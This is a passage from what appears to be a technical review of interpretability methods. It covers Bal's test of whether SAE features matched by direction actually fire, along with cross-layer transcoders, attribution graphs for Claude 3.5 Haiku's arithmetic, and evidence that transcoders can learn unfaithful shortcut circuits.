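Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested whether SAE features that match true features in direction also fire when those true features are present. Bal used a small artificial model that compresses 32 known features into 8 dimensions. The model represented the 22 most important features and dropped the other 10. Bal trained SAEs with 128 features on the compressed vectors and paired each of the 22 true features with the SAE feature closest in direction. A true feature counted as recovered if the absolute cosine between the pair was at least 0.90. Bal then presented each true feature alone 500 times and called the match "causally inert" if the paired SAE feature never fired.

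The abstract's figure of up to 77% inert among recovered features in a poor SAE is misleading because it comes from 17 of 22 best matches, most of which had not reached 0.90. Bal identifies only one of the 17 as above 0.90. A rerun that fixed every source of randomness gave a cleaner count. In that rerun, 3 of 18 recovered features (17%) were inert in the poor SAE, with $K$ = 13, and 2 of 22 (9%) were inert in the good one, with $K$ = 4.

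All five inert matches in the rerun had cosines above 0.98. They occurred because the toy model had stored pairs of features in opposite directions. True features 1 and 8 formed such a pair, and both matched SAE feature 78 in the good SAE. That SAE feature fired every time for feature 1 and never for feature 8, because an SAE passes only positive values. Forcing it on with its direction reversed still raised feature 8 in the output 310 times as much as it moved the other features on average. A researcher could therefore use SAE feature 78's direction to control feature 8, even though watching that SAE feature wouldn't detect it.

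Checking the sign would have exposed all five matches, since their true cosines are close to −1. This error would not occur in SAE Match or the Gemma flow graphs, which use signed products, but it could occur in Song and colleagues' consistency score, which uses absolute cosines. The more general failure is the inert match at 0.92 from the first run, where TopK kept selecting other features.

Bal also checked Bloom's layer-8 SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts with eight positive and eight negative prompts each. Only seven concepts matched an SAE feature at a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of those seven features never fired on its concept. Seven matches are too few to estimate how often this happens. The matches also looked doubtful, since a single feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

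Interventions can push the model into states that ordinary text never produces. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) finds that nearly all of a typical steering change lies outside the range of variation in the prompts used to select the feature. A strong association on those prompts therefore needn't predict a strong steering effect, and even a strong effect doesn't show what the feature normally does.

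### Building the links into the dictionary

An SAE describes what a vector contains, not how the next layer computes with it. A transcoder is a similar network that predicts an MLP's output from its input, so the transcoder's features approximate the MLP's computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

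Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream that the MLP at layer $\ell$ reads, the features and the predicted output are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}) \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

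Replacing every MLP with these predictions gives a "replacement model". The 10-million-feature replacement for the 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original on half of the test prompts.

To study one prompt, the researchers build a local replacement model. They freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from earlier ones, and the scaling factors used in normalisation. They also add an error node wherever the transcoders' prediction differs from the real MLP output. The local model then reproduces the original exactly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the match is exact because the error nodes add back whatever the transcoders miss, so it isn't evidence that the features are right.

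With attention and normalisation frozen, each feature's encoder output is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The contribution of source $s$ to target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's firing strength. The weight $w_{s \to t}$ measures how strongly the target's encoder responds to what the source writes, after it has passed through residual connections and frozen attention. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows between features, input tokens, error nodes and possible next tokens. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers keep only the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the output.

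The arrows can reveal an AND merge that a similarity score would miss. Suppose a target has a threshold of 1.2 and receives 1.0 from a capital-city feature, 0.6 from a JSON feature and 0.1 from an error node. The total is 1.7, so the target fires. The total would be 0.7 without the capital-city feature and 1.1 without the JSON feature. Both totals are below the threshold, so both features are necessary.

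Ameisen and colleagues found conjunctive features in Claude 3.5 Haiku's arithmetic. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", a feature for a number ending in 6 and one for a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which promotes features for sums ending in 5. A separate path estimates the rough size of the answer. Suppressing the features for the final 6 also suppressed the combination feature and the features for a sum ending in 5, but left the rough-size path mostly intact. The model then answered 98 instead of 95.

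Simple arithmetic explains why the model needs the intermediate step. Suppose a feature adds up separate inputs from the two numbers, and write $f(6,9)$ for its encoder output, including the bias and threshold, when they end in 6 and 9. Then

$$f(6,9) + f(7,8) = f(6,8) + f(7,9)$$

If the feature fires on both 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, both terms on the left are positive, so at least one term on the right must be too. The feature would then wrongly fire on 6 + 8, 7 + 9, or both. Likewise, a feature that simply adds a task input to a context input can't fire on both capital-city questions in JSON and recipes in pirate speech without also firing on capital-city questions in pirate speech, recipes in JSON, or both.

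### What the perturbation checks can confirm

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues checked it by changing features in the original model. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and measured the effect on downstream features. The graph's predicted influences had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects.

Part of this agreement is built into the method. The researchers also keep the attention patterns frozen during these checks, and a direct arrow already measures how much the source's decoder feeds the target's encoder. They acknowledge that such arrows are "nearly forced to be confirmed". The checks are informative about knock-on effects. If the graph shows that A drives B and B drives C, suppressing A will lower B almost automatically, but C will respond as predicted only if the step from B to C is also right.

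One layer after a change, its effects in the local replacement model and the original model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew substantially over later layers. The interventions in the case studies were also coarse, since the researchers usually changed groups of related features together, often reversed their strengths instead of setting them to zero, and chose the range of layers with the largest effect.

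A graph built with attention frozen also doesn't show why the model attended to particular tokens. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traced its answer, "B", back to the correct option but didn't show how the model had identified that option. For a JSON instruction, a graph could show information moving from the instruction to the answer without showing why the model attended to the instruction. If the context affects the task mainly by redirecting attention, the graph will omit the main step.

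### When a shortcut hides the step that matters

Cross-layer features make graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately on each layer produced a path through seven successive Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version replaced them with features at layer 1. But in the separate transcoders, Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph left out this interaction. If it also occurs in the original model, the shorter graph misrepresents that model, a risk Lindsey and colleagues raised when they introduced crosscoders.

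*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows the problem in a toy model that computes a logical function in known steps. The transcoder reproduced the model's behaviour, but it replaced the chain of steps with a sum of direct links from input to output, so it did not show how the model computed the function.

The training penalty can encourage such shortcuts. Ameisen and colleagues penalise each feature by the length of all its decoder vectors joined into one. With lengths of 3 and 4 at two layers, as in the earlier crosscoder example, extending the first feature to the second layer adds only 2 to its joined length, whereas a separate feature there would add 4. Their actual penalty levels off for large values, which favours the shortcut even more. The summed penalty that Lindsey and colleagues used would add 4 either way.

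A cross-layer transcoder could give the wrong answer about which layer combines two features. Suppose a model combines a question with its format at layer 10 and uses the result at layer 14. If early transcoder features write the layer-14 output directly, the graph will show no combination at layer 10. The evidence that this happens in real language models is preliminary. Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes lead to sharply different explanations of the same behaviour, but it's hard to tell which is right when the true mechanism is unknown.

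### Does the transcoder compute what the MLP computes?

A transcoder for a single layer can also learn a feature that the model doesn't have. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a transcoder to imitate a model that outputs the absolute value of each number in its input separately. When one input, with 1 in three places and 0 elsewhere, made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature for that whole pattern. Using one feature for the pattern is sparser than using three separate ones, so the sparsity penalty is lower.

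Like an SAE, a transcoder could learn a conjunctive feature for capital-city questions in JSON just because the combination is common, even if the MLP processes the question and the format separately. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes the general point that you can't tell two mechanisms apart from their outputs if those outputs are equal.

Olah suggests comparing derivatives as well as outputs. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives, which shows how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the original toy model, changing one input affects only the corresponding output, but with the invented feature, changing any of the three inputs affects all three outputs. Training the transcoder to match the model's Jacobian removed the invented feature, although it slightly distorted the others.

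In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) made this comparison for 13 public transcoders on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They found that many transcoder features closely copy a single MLP neuron. In late layers, these "neuron features" account for more than half of all feature activations. They also match the MLP's Jacobian, but the other features generally don't.

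The neuron features are also far more reproducible. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, roughly 94% of the neuron features had a close match in a run with another seed, compared with about 9% of the other features. An arrow between two neuron features is therefore much more likely to describe the MLP than an arrow between other features. But neuron features are much rarer in early layers, where the MLP may first combine some inputs.

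Conjunctive features may mostly fall outside this better-supported group. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that detect specific two-word phrases, a simple kind of conjunction. For 75.6% of 1,500 phrases, the text that most strongly activated the selected transcoder feature contained the phrase, compared with close to zero for single neurons. Finding such a feature in a graph doesn't show whether the model spreads the combination over many neurons or the transcoder learned it because it is common.
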